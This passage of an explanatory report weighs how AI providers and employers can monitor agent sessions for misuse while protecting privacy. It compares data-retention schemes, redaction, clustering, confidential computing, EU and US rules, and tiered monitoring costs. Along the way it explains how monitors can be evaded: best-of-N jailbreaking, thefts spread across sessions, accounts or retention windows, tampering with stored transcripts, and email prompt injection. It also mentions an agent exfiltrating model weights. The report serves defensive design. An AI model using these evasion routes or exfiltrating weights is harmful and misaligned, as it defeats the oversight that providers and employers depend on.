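A lawsuit filed in July may test whether Meta kept its promise to use the data only to train models. According to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*, the plaintiffs allege that the company used several internal AI systems to help choose whom to lay off. HCAMag's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* reports that their complaint also describes the tracking programme, which they say captured emails and messages. A judge refused to halt the layoffs but hasn't decided whether the allegations are true.

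### An assistant that reads both sides

Claude Duet, the always-on personal agent that Anthropic launched in October 2026, can search a user's Gmail and Slack for missed messages. Every conversation it reads includes at least one other person. Duet's early version is open only to individual US subscribers, and Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* notes that business plans aren't included. If the clerk connects her work mailbox, she does so under her own contract with Anthropic, and her employer may not know. Arnold & Porter points out that a separate work phone wouldn't prevent this, because the agent connects to accounts rather than devices.

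Federal wiretap law is unlikely to prevent the clerk from letting a person or an AI agent read her correspondence, because she is a party to it. Even in states that require everyone's consent, Duet's legal risk is lower because it mostly reads messages that have already arrived. It checks accounts every few hours, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. An agent that joined phone calls or read messages as they came in would be at greater risk.

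The closest pending case may be *Thele v. Google*. The plaintiffs claim that Google turned on Gemini features by default and used them to analyse people's email, chats and video meetings without informed consent. In an older dispute over Gmail, a federal judge in California refused in 2013 to dismiss claims that Google had illegally scanned email for advertising. The judge didn't accept that people without Gmail accounts had consented merely by writing to people who had one. No final judgment on the merits followed. A personal agent is easier to defend because the user asked it to read the messages and benefits when it does. But courts haven't decided whether that request also covers everything the provider may do with what the user's correspondents wrote.

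Duet's own safeguards depend on the user's consent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that Duet needs explicit consent before it shares health or financial details, and that an instruction to send them can count as that consent. If the clerk tells Duet to forward the bookkeeper's email to her boss, Duet could treat her instruction as consent to share the news of the colleague's sick leave. The safeguard protects the clerk from a careless agent but does little to protect the colleague.

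In Europe, the GDPR's exemption for household activities would cover a user who sorted only her family's mail. It doesn't cover work correspondence or the company that supplies the agent, so the user's employer or the provider would need a legal basis for reading outsiders' messages, most likely legitimate interest again. Summarising a letter for the user who received it is a modest intrusion, but keeping its contents for years is harder to justify, and Duet keeps its memory until the user deletes it. If the bookkeeper found out and asked the clerk to stop, the clerk could disconnect her mailbox, but that wouldn't delete what Duet had already saved from it.

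## Can a provider detect misuse without keeping its customers' data?

The furniture maker's agent runs on a rented model, so the supplier's emails pass through the provider's servers. The provider wants to catch people who misuse the model, but many businesses don't want the provider to keep what they send. Some of them get a promise called zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines this as not retaining a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. A program can still check each request before the provider discards it, but that check can miss a theft spread over three sessions that each look harmless.

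### What the provider has to remember

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described to reporters a case in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could come from a student, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

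Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a different example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A filter that keeps no record of earlier prompts can't distinguish the 400th attempt from the first. If each variation had a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sent 500 would have a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

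Anthropic's example is the weaker argument for keeping text, because a provider could notice 400 blocked prompts by counting them for each account. OpenAI's documentation seems to allow such a count under ZDR, since it excludes customer content from the monitoring logs but lists classifier outputs separately, as metadata. A count doesn't help with Houze's example, or with the agent that changed a supplier's bank details on Monday and paid an invoice on Friday, because the filter finds nothing to count. In those cases, the provider needs some record of what people asked or what the agent did.

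In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that a system can detect behaviour over time only if it retains some information over time. A provider that promises to do this without keeping the text must therefore store something else, or have somebody else store the text.

Detection also depends on how long the provider keeps the data. Anthropic chose a 30-day retention period for its most capable models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company argues for storing data for a meaningful period, but not specifically for 30 days. If a theft takes three steps, a 30-day window will never contain all three when the thief waits 16 days between steps, or even two when the thief waits 31.

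### Exceptions to "zero"

ZDR covers less than its name suggests, especially for agents. By late November 2026, OpenAI's documentation listed these exceptions, among others:

- If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review. US law requires it to report such material.
- Processed text can remain in encrypted form on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours, which makes repeated requests cheaper.
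- Some services aren't eligible for ZDR at all. They include file storage and a service for agents, which keep data until the customer deletes it.
- When a model uses a tool on somebody else's server, the owner of that server sets the retention rules.

The furniture maker could therefore have ZDR for its model and still leave copies of the supplier's contract with a file service and a search tool. ZDR also doesn't cover its staff's personal accounts. OpenAI doesn't offer it on consumer plans, and Anthropic was already keeping consumer conversations before it changed the rules for businesses.

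### From Anthropic's 30 days to the customer's own cloud

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that giving all customers zero data retention would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. It also set a goal of producing an internal report on retention, which went to the company's leadership on March 29. On May 5, Anthropic announced that it would set no new public goal on retention but had begun a major project to change its practices for certain future models.

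On June 9, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it began requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for both, even for customers who had zero data retention (ZDR) with its other models. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's stated reason for the requirement was that classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by analyzing many requests together.

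Anthropic also bars its own staff from reading the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged them, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Customers still objected, though according to Help Net Security they objected to who would review the data, not to review itself. A bank or law firm that lets another company store sensitive material has to tell its own clients and rewrite contracts. Rules may also limit who can see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft, which sells access to Anthropic's models, restricted their use internally.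 Mentat's blog post *Zero, with an asterisk* dates the restriction to the day after the launch.

Willing also writes that storing such data with the provider violates the GDPR. This is too strong as a general claim, because the law allows a company to have a provider store data under a suitable contract. But the paperwork alone could deter a cautious buyer.

In an August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI didn't follow, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said would detect patterns across interactions while preserving ZDR. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites reports that Microsoft was among the early testers, and that The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's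 unhappy customers.

The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, posted that the company had been working with more than 100 customers on automated monitoring of data that stays on their own infrastructure. According to The Stack, he wrote that the two companies had arrived at "the same solution". Anthropic formally announced the work on September 1 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

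Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use its Fable models with ZDR. It had called retention essential for catching sophisticated attacks, so it was accepting a gap in detection for these customers. The gap may be small, because under *Covered Models* the exception applies only to customers' internal business applications, the real-time classifiers keep running, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception in response to misuse. Still, the exception suggests that Anthropic was willing to give up some detection to keep large customers.

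### What was running in late November

Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. It worked on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not yet through Microsoft's. For customers without an exception, the 30-day rule still applied to all six models that Anthropic had designated by then, including the newest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

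By then, OpenAI's documentation covered ZDR with Private Safety Processing, which requires customers to set up their own storage, and a variant in which OpenAI stores the text. OpenAI was also in the early stages of testing a more ambitious method called "private inference". According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, this method would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its technology processes them.

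### The route a transcript takes

Suppose the furniture maker qualifies for Anthropic's system and uses Claude through Amazon's cloud. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* and Metz each describe parts of what happens next.

1. The agent sends the eleven emails and the contract to Claude. A real-time classifier checks each request by itself.
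2. The service moves the prompt and the response into the furniture maker's own cloud storage, encrypted with the furniture maker's key, and promptly deletes its temporary copy.
3. Anthropic's detection software scans the stored text from time to time. On this route, Amazon operates the software, and the text never leaves Amazon's cloud.
4. If the software detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". This contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the transcripts, but no prompts or responses.
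5. The furniture maker's security staff look up those transcripts, decide what happened and report back. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't open the text.

Anthropic's software has to decrypt a transcript to scan it, so the customer's key doesn't hide the text from the software. The key mainly lets the furniture maker control and log access. The text is protected from Anthropic's staff only if the software passes on nothing except the alert.

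Metz reports that the software does "occasional 15-minute scans", so it mostly reviews sessions after the fact. It would probably have been too slow to stop the first leak from Hugging Face, which came three minutes after an agent's upload.

Storage should cost little. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system and expects the storage fees to be immaterial. The invented company would pay $900 a month to store 30 days of transcripts, which supports this, although cloud providers also charge for reading and moving data. Staff are a bigger expense, because the company would have to supply the 21 reviewers itself if a monitor raised 1,009 flags a day. Gogia says of OpenAI's system that ZDR moves the work of investigating rather than removing it, and the same is true here.

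In OpenAI's version, automated systems also look for patterns in text that stays in storage the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI: Private Retention |
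|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer | OpenAI |
| Who controls the keys | Not the customer, by default | The customer | The customer | The customer, according to OpenAI's August post |
| Who runs the detector | Anthropic | Anthropic, or Amazon and Google in their own clouds | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What the developer's staff can see after a flag | The flagged text | An alert without the text | Category and severity | Category and severity |
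| Who reads the flagged text | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer's staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

The last column is less certain than the others. In an August post, OpenAI promised that its staff would have no copy of the customer's keys and therefore couldn't read the text. But its documentation excludes the text from human review "unless required by applicable law", an exception that would be odd if nobody at OpenAI could decrypt the text. The exception may refer only to images of child abuse, which OpenAI keeps separately.

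Under this arrangement, OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, according to the same documentation. This is sampled monitoring, so it would usually miss a theft spread over three sessions.

Customer-held storage has a related weakness. A thief with stolen passwords for three companies could carry out one step of a theft through each company's account, and no single company's records would show the whole theft. In its September announcement, Anthropic promises to correlate activity across accounts, but doesn't specify whether this includes accounts that belong to different customers.

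### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Both designs work best against somebody the customer also wants to catch. If a thief uses the furniture maker's stolen password to attack other companies, the furniture maker has a strong reason to read the alert and lock him out. The same is usually true of a dishonest employee, unless she works on the security team that receives the alerts.

If the furniture maker itself is running a fraud, Anthropic's system sends the most detailed evidence to the fraudster. Anthropic receives its own alert, and its enforcement rules still apply, so it could suspend the account. But it would have to decide without seeing what happened, relying mainly on the customer's report for details.

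A provider that sees only categories and severities would find a dishonest report hard to spot, because it would look much like an honest one. With the invented company's figures, an honest customer that received 1,009 flags would report about 1,000 of them (99.1%) as false alarms, and a dishonest one would report all 1,009.

A provider could learn more from the number of alerts. Suppose half of a customer's 1,000 daily sessions are fraudulent, and the monitor catches 90% of them. It will raise about 450 alerts a day, compared with about one for an honest business of the same size. Metadata can therefore expose a company whose main business is crime, but not a largely honest company that uses an agent to falsify one set of accounts.

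A customer that controls the storage might also delete or change a transcript before the next scan. A provider could detect this by keeping a hash of each transcript, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The provider couldn't recover the original from the hash, however. Neither company explains in its announcement how it deals with this problem.

OpenAI has a stronger remedy, which it calls Safety Retention. If it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can make certain models ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag on those models and have people read it. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a customer who is misusing the models time to stop or switch providers. It also can't read earlier conversations that it didn't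 keep.

If OpenAI wrongly suspends the furniture maker, the furniture maker can appeal and choose whether to share the relevant messages as evidence, but it may not get its account back if it refuses. In August, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details of how the system would handle false positives. If false positives are common, customers will often end up sending OpenAI the text that the system was supposed to keep private.

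### Whose privacy improves

These systems protect a company's secrets from its provider, but they do much less to protect the people whose words are in the transcripts, and may leave some of them worse off. Under the 30-day rule, a reviewer at Anthropic who had never heard of the clerk might have read her flagged session, whereas the reader under the new system works for her employer and may know her, her boss and the warehouse manager.

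The employer may also have a record it didn't have before. With ordinary ZDR, the provider discards the text, and the furniture maker may never have kept a copy. To use the new system, the furniture maker stores 30 days of prompts and responses in an account it controls. Anthropic can't use this text to train its models, but the furniture maker's managers could still search it for complaints about the boss. A court could also order the furniture maker to hand it over.

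A careful employer could let only the security team open transcripts, and only those named in a Safety Case. The system allows this because the customer sets the access policy and can log every use. But the employer decides whether to restrict access this way, and the bookkeeper at the supplier has no say.

### What anyone outside can check

Under Anthropic's system, a customer can look in its own storage to see what the service saved, read its own logs to see who opened the files, and read flagged transcripts to judge whether the flags were right. It can't see from these logs whether the provider made another copy before the text reached the customer's storage, or how many harmful sessions the detector missed.

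The public can check almost nothing directly. Neither company's announcement gives a catch rate or a false-positive rate, so the only evidence that the new systems match the old level of safety is the companies' own descriptions. Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important. Their approval is decent evidence that the storage and access rules suit large companies, but weaker evidence about detection, because customers mostly asked for control over their data and had little reason to test how well the system catches dishonest customers.

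Gogia considers OpenAI's architecture entirely feasible, since security teams have long worked with signals derived from data instead of the data itself. He expects verification to be the hard part. Willing suggests that buyers ask whether the provider keeps logs, metadata and safety signals as well as prompts, and which countries' authorities can access the machines. Even good answers would not show whether the detector works. Testing it with planted attacks could help show that without exposing anyone's real correspondence.

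### Removing names before the monitor reads

Another approach is redaction, which removes personal details from the text before anyone stores or reads it. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small redaction model that detects eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. According to EgoistAI's *OpenAI's Privacy Filter*, the model found 98.08% of the details in a corrected version of a public benchmark, and 96.79% of what it marked was correct.

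Those are good figures, but a transcript contains many details. If a transcript held 100 and the filter had an independent 1.92% chance of missing each one, the filter would miss about two on average and remove all 100 from only 14% of such transcripts. The benchmark also may not resemble office correspondence.

Even perfect redaction of these eight categories would leave identifying clues, such as the sick leave in the bookkeeper's email. It would also remove evidence. A monitor can't detect that an agent changed a supplier's bank account if the filter has replaced both account numbers with the same blank. A better filter would replace each number with its own code and use the same code every time. The monitor could then detect the change without access to the numbers, but anyone who held the list of codes could recover the numbers.

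### Reading summaries of groups

A provider can also have a model summarise conversations, sort the summaries into groups and show analysts only the groups. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* describes how the company studies traffic to improve its safeguards and combines summaries of many interactions to detect large-scale harms such as influence operations.

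This works well when the harm is large and repetitive. If 5,000 accounts ask for slightly different versions of the same political message, the system groups their requests, and analysts can investigate that group without reading everyone's conversations. But the system protects individuals by hiding small groups. If analysts see only groups of at least 1,000 sessions, the invented company's 300 harmful sessions a month will never appear as their own group, even if all 300 have the same cause.

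Lowering the limit would reveal more harm, but also more about individuals. A group of three sessions labelled "late deliveries caused by illness at a varnish supplier" would offer little anonymity. Even with summaries, the provider has to store either the text or the summaries until it has enough of them to form groups. Whether storing summaries is compatible with ZDR depends on how the contract defines customer content.

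### A computer that its owner can't look into

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while a program works on it, so the people who run the machine can't read it. Before the customer releases its key, the hardware produces a signed statement identifying the running program, a step called remote attestation. A provider could run its misuse detector in such an environment and let out only alerts. A customer that trusts the hardware maker would then not have to rely only on the provider's promise about what the provider's staff can see.

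Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues for this approach in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk abstract. He claims that these techniques give stronger, more easily audited guarantees than a written policy. The abstract gives no measurements, and it lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

Updates make this difficult. Attackers change their methods, so a provider has to keep changing its detector. Each new version has a new fingerprint, and someone has to check that the new version doesn't secretly send text to the provider. If the provider publishes the code for anyone to check, attackers can study it for gaps. A trusted auditor could inspect each version in private, but customers would then have to rely on the auditor's word.

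Attestation also proves only which program ran, not whether that program can detect fraud. Nobody at the provider can look at the evidence, which protects customers' privacy but makes appeals hard.

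## What rules could govern full monitoring?

A sealed computer can stop a provider's staff from reading a transcript, but people still have to decide what the detector should look for, who may open a flagged session, and what may happen to the clerk afterwards. A company can settle these points in a written policy or an agreement with its staff, and lawmakers can settle some of them for it. To compare the possible rules, it helps to ask what harm the monitor would still catch, who would see people's words, what the rule would cost, and how it could fail.

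### What the AI Act demands

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, will require developers to build high-risk AI systems that can automatically log events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise risks and monitor the system in use. The duty, postponed this summer, starts on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and managing staff, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

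According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system according to its instructions, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Developers must keep theirs for the same minimum period under a separate article, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

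None of this specifies what share of an agent's activity must be monitored. Depending on the developer's instructions, a company might satisfy the duty to monitor by having a model read every transcript, or by looking at an error chart once a week. The people in the records also get little extra protection. Employers must inform affected workers, and people must be told when a system helps make decisions about them, but the supplier's bookkeeper belongs to neither group. An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk anyway, though one that filters job applications is.

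*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs won't satisfy the Act where people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles or to oversight that nobody properly exercised, neither of which appears in a list of tool calls. The paper proposes a minimum standard for recording interactions between people and AI. To meet a standard like this, the furniture maker might have to record how long the clerk looked at a draft before approving it. That would document the agent's safety better, but it would also monitor the clerk more closely.

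### What data protection authorities recommend

The Turkish law firm Egemenoglu lists four data protection authorities that have published papers on agents since November 2025: those of the EU, the UK, Spain and Turkey. The Spanish paper, AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), covers logs in some detail.

In its guidance, the AEPD wants companies to log the information that each of an agent's reasoning processes handled and the sources it used, so that the agent's work can be traced. But it also warns that log files can add up to a profile of an employee, and recommends collecting only what traceability and security require, replacing names with pseudonyms and setting expiry dates. The law blog Inside Privacy reads the guidance as a warning that excessive logs can themselves become intrusive monitoring.

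One of the AEPD's proposals eases this conflict. If several kinds of work share a component, such as a language model, the component should record only the source and type of each request. The content goes into a separate log for each kind of work. At the furniture maker, the bookkeeper's email would then be stored only in the invoice log, not in the model's or search tool's logs. If she asked the company to delete it, the company would need to search only that log.

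The AEPD also wants companies to limit data for each operation, not just for the task as a whole. A spelling check on an email doesn't need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the email doesn't need to analyse its content. A company could split its monitor in the same way. One program would compare bank details and approvals, and another would search incoming mail for hidden instructions without access to the name of the clerk who received it. Each program would process less personal data, but both might miss a theft that can be detected only by comparing the mail with the payment.

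The guidance mentions agents that monitor other agents as one way to detect unusual behaviour, so the authority evidently doesn't consider machine monitoring unlawful in itself. It doesn't specify how much of an agent's work a company should monitor, and it describes itself as an introduction that doesn't claim to be complete.

### Senator Warner's bill

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate consumer agents. The bill would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms and require the agent to keep auditable records in real time. It was pending in the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote.

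The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Warner (2026) released in June, would let users see these records on request and have them deleted. The agent couldn't use or keep data for advertising, behavioural profiling, sale or any other secondary commercial purpose, and users couldn't waive these protections. Each affected user would count as a separate violation when fines are calculated.

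The draft defines protected data as information that someone could reasonably link to a specific person, who needn't be the user. So if the clerk's personal agent read the bookkeeper's email, the ban on secondary uses would arguably protect the bookkeeper too. But only the clerk could see the records or order their deletion. A dishonest user could also use the right to deletion to destroy evidence.

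The bill wouldn't cover most agents that work inside a company, because it concerns access to platforms with more than 50 million US customers. It also doesn't require anyone to read the records it mandates. A company that followed the AI Act, the Spanish guidance and Warner's draft would have good logs but would still have to decide how much of them to review.

### Six rules compared

| Rule | Harm the monitor would still catch | Who sees people's words | Cost | How it could fail |
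|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match monitoring to risk | Most harm in sessions rated risky, very little elsewhere | A model reads the risky sessions, and people read its flags | Low | Somebody rates a dangerous agent as harmless |
| A machine reads everything, people read only flags | Any harm the monitor recognises | A model sees everyone's words, people see flagged sessions | High, unless a cheap filter reads first | Reviewers tire, or managers get access to the archive |
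| Fix a list of purposes that excludes performance management | Only the kinds on the list | The same readers, with fewer uses for what they learn | Very low | Managers add purposes after an incident |
| Delete text early and log access | Harm that comes to light before deletion | Fewer people over time | Low | Slow frauds outlast the text, or nobody checks the access log |
| Agree the rules with workers' representatives | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Time to negotiate | Nobody speaks for outsiders |
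| Have independent auditors check the monitor and its operators | More, if the company repairs the faults they find | Auditors may become additional readers | Fees and staff time | The auditor depends on the client, or sees only what the client selects |

The rules in the first two rows set how much a machine reads. The other rules limit what people do with the results, so a company can add them to either of the first two.

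### Matching monitoring to risk

In their July 2026 article, Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to put agents into tiers, so that an agent that summarises meeting notes gets less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. They compare current practice to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor by the price of its sensors. They consider tiers urgent because agents increasingly act for themselves. Tools that edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

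Their article gives no test for sorting agents into tiers. The AEPD's "rule of 2", as the law firm Freshfields summarises it, could serve as one. Under this rule, an agent should always have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and acts autonomously. The agent in the late invoice example reads a stranger's email, opens messages that mention someone's illness and enters a payment in the ledger, so it belongs in the top tier. An agent that only summarises an internal meeting belongs in a lower tier.

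Suppose 100,000 of the invented company's million daily sessions meet all three conditions, including eight of the ten harmful sessions. The costly monitor reads all 100,000 and a random 1% of the others. As before, it catches 90% of the harmful sessions it reads and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| Per day | Tiered monitoring | Full reading by the costly monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a model reads | 109,000 | 1,000,000 |
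| Cost of machine reading | about $44,000 | $405,000 |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 7.2 | 9 |
| Flags for people to check | about 116 | 1,009 |
| Full-time reviewers | 2.4 | 21 |

Tiering finds 80% as much harm as full monitoring for 11% of the cost, and no person or machine reads the other 891,000 sessions. This is well worth it if sessions are sorted into the right tiers. But two harmful sessions occur in the lower tier every day, and the monitor would find one only about once every eight weeks.

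In one of Srikumar and Nguyen's examples, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker email the assistant instructions to send out a user's sensitive files. A company that rated agents by job description might have put an office assistant in the bottom tier, but the rule of 2 would have put it in the top one because it read strangers' mail, had access to files and could send them out. Ratings also go out of date when someone connects an agent to a new tool, so software should work out the tier from the agent's permissions at the start of each session.

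Srikumar and Nguyen also answer people who would rather restrict agents than monitor them, for example by running them in isolated environments. They argue that restrictions alone work only if the company can predict how agents will fail, and that monitoring is for the failures it can't predict. This is a good argument for monitoring, but it counts against relying on tiers, because a company has to predict where harm will occur to decide what to leave unmonitored.

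### When a single session could be grave

The case for full coverage is strongest where a single event could do irreversible damage. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. The company expects to have reached its "eyes on everything" state by then. If an agent copied such a model to a stranger's server, sampling that would detect this kind of fault within a month would be too slow to help.

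For the invented company, whether full monitoring is worth the money depends on the size of the loss it could prevent. Suppose that once a year, one session in a tier nobody thought risky leaks a valuable database, and that an alarm would come in time to prevent the loss. Reading everything with the costly monitor costs about $148 million a year and has a 90% chance of catching the leak, so judged by this leak alone, it is worth the money only if the leak would cost more than about $164 million. The cascade costs about $15 million a year. If its cheap filter forwards 90% of harmful sessions, the cascade has an 81% chance of catching the leak and is worth the money if the leak would cost more than about $18 million.

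An AI developer could easily lose more than $164 million if a leading model were stolen, so it can justify the cost of reading everything its internal agents do. The furniture maker has nothing that valuable to leak. A company in between can combine the two approaches, using an expensive monitor on the top tier and a cheap filter on everything else. This loses the privacy of leaving most sessions unread, but it gives the company a chance to catch harm that nobody predicted.

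### Limits on use, storage and access

If a machine reads everything, the easiest way to protect staff is to list the purposes for which monitoring is permitted. The European Commission's *Employment* page warns that AI systems that monitor performance and behaviour may undermine data protection and privacy. If the list leaves out performance management, the monitor is less likely to count as high-risk under the AI Act's rules on evaluating workers (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

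The employer also has to keep to the list. According to Faegre Drinker, another law firm, the European Commission's draft guidelines would leave routine, low-impact tools outside the high-risk rules, but not tools whose outputs materially affect workers' rights or prospects. The Act's exemption for some listed systems also doesn't apply to those that profile people, for example by evaluating their reliability.

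A company can build the list into the software. The monitor could choose from a fixed set of labels, such as "payment without approval", and managers could not ask it other questions. Some security warnings will still be hard to separate from comments on an employee's performance, such as a warning that a clerk approves every payment without looking. The company could fix the approval screen or retrain the whole team before singling out the clerk.

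Early deletion limits the damage if the other rules fail. If the company kept transcripts for 30 days instead of a year, a thief who copied the archive would get 30 million sessions instead of 365 million. The AI Act requires records of relevant events from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but these needn't include every word. A company could delete the text after 30 days and keep a log showing that an agent opened a mailbox, changed a supplier's bank details and entered a payment. The log would still help investigators with a fraud discovered after three months, although they couldn't read the email that caused it.

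It also matters who can open the text before then. Anthropic reports that when large US banks advised it on customer-held storage, one group asked what automated review can see and under what conditions a person may look. An access log makes those conditions enforceable, provided somebody checks it. A program can do most of the checking by matching each opening of a transcript to a flag and reporting any opening that has no match.

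Limits like these tend to get lost when a transcript moves between companies. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared log format that records which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed. They want the format to include privacy protections from the start, covering what companies log, who can see the logs and how long companies keep them. The bookkeeper's email could then carry a label, readable by every vendor's software, that permits only fraud checks and gives a deletion date.

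A label works only in software that follows it, and a shared format would also make transcripts easier to combine and sell. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that the industry will need time to agree on a format, so they advise companies to start with tiers.

### Agreement with the staff

Workers' representatives are well placed to notice when a security tool turns into a management tool, because their members will complain. The AI Act preserves employers' existing duties to inform and consult them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92*. They can judge a monitor only if the company gives them the number of false alarms for each job, because an overall false-positive rate would hide how often the monitor wrongly flags purchasing clerks.

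An agreement could also shift exposure onto people who have no part in negotiating it. Staff might bargain for pseudonyms in every transcript, while the names of suppliers and customers stayed readable. The company's data protection officer could speak for these outsiders, but she would still work for the company.

### Checking the monitor and its operators

An auditor can check a good deal without reading anyone's correspondence.

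| What the auditor wants to know | What it needs | Personal data involved |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company record every session? | Session counts from the archive and from the model's usage meter | None |
| How much harm does the monitor catch? | Invented harmful sessions, planted among the real ones | None |
| Do reviewers open transcripts without a reason? | The access log | Reviewers' identities, which can be pseudonyms |
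| Do reviewers dismiss real harm? | A sample of dismissed flags | The text of real sessions |
| What happened in an incident? | Complete transcripts | Everything in them |

If the usage meter shows 1.1 million sessions and the archive holds 1 million, the company has failed to record about 9% of its agents' sessions. Planted sessions give a less precise measurement. If the monitor catches 90 out of 100, its true catch rate for that kind of session could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. The auditor also has to keep inventing new cases, or the company may tune its monitor to the old ones.

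Warner's draft bill would require the bodies that certify consumer agents to be independent. A certifier couldn't belong to an agent provider or large platform, or get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform. But it could still get a third of its income from each of three providers, and might hesitate to upset any of them. Certified agents would also be presumed to comply with the law, which would give providers a reason to look for a lenient certifier.

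Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 that his company would match this, according to the news agency ANI. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments can support such access, including who pays the evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent. The roadmap doesn't cover the privacy of the employees whose words the evaluators may read.

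Evaluators could do much of their routine work with counts, planted sessions and access logs. They would need real text to judge dismissed flags or reconstruct an incident, as METR did when it examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI. A sensible rule would let them start with the data that exposes nobody and open real sessions when that isn't enough. The evaluators should decide when to open them, because a company with that power could use its employees' privacy as an excuse to hide a failure.

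### A specimen policy

The invented company could adopt the following policy.

1. The company records every session. An agent whose sessions it can't record gets no access to tools.
2. If an agent processes text from outsiders, can open sensitive data and can act without approval, the costly monitor reads the whole session. A cheap filter reads every other session and passes the most suspicious 5% to the costly monitor. A second monitor re-reads any flags from this lower tier before a person sees them.
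3. The monitors report suspected fraud, data leaks, sabotage, prompt injection and attempts to evade controls. They don't report on anyone's mood, opinions or quality of work, and managers may not use flags in performance reviews.
4. People open a transcript only after a flag, or as part of a daily check of 50 randomly chosen flags that the second monitor dismissed. Reviewers see pseudonyms instead of user IDs. Two people must approve any decision to identify an employee or to search for a named person, and they must write down the reason.
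5. The company deletes the text after 30 days, except in confirmed cases or where the law requires it to keep the text. It keeps a log of events without the text for six months.
6. A program matches every opening of a transcript to a flag, a random check or an approved search. It sends any mismatch to the auditor and the workers' representatives.
7. The company adds a new purpose only if the representatives agree. Its email signatures tell outsiders about the monitoring and name a person who handles their objections.
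8. Twice a year, an independent auditor plants at least 100 harmful sessions. The company publishes the share that its monitors caught, the number of false alarms, and its coverage for recording, machine reading and human reading.

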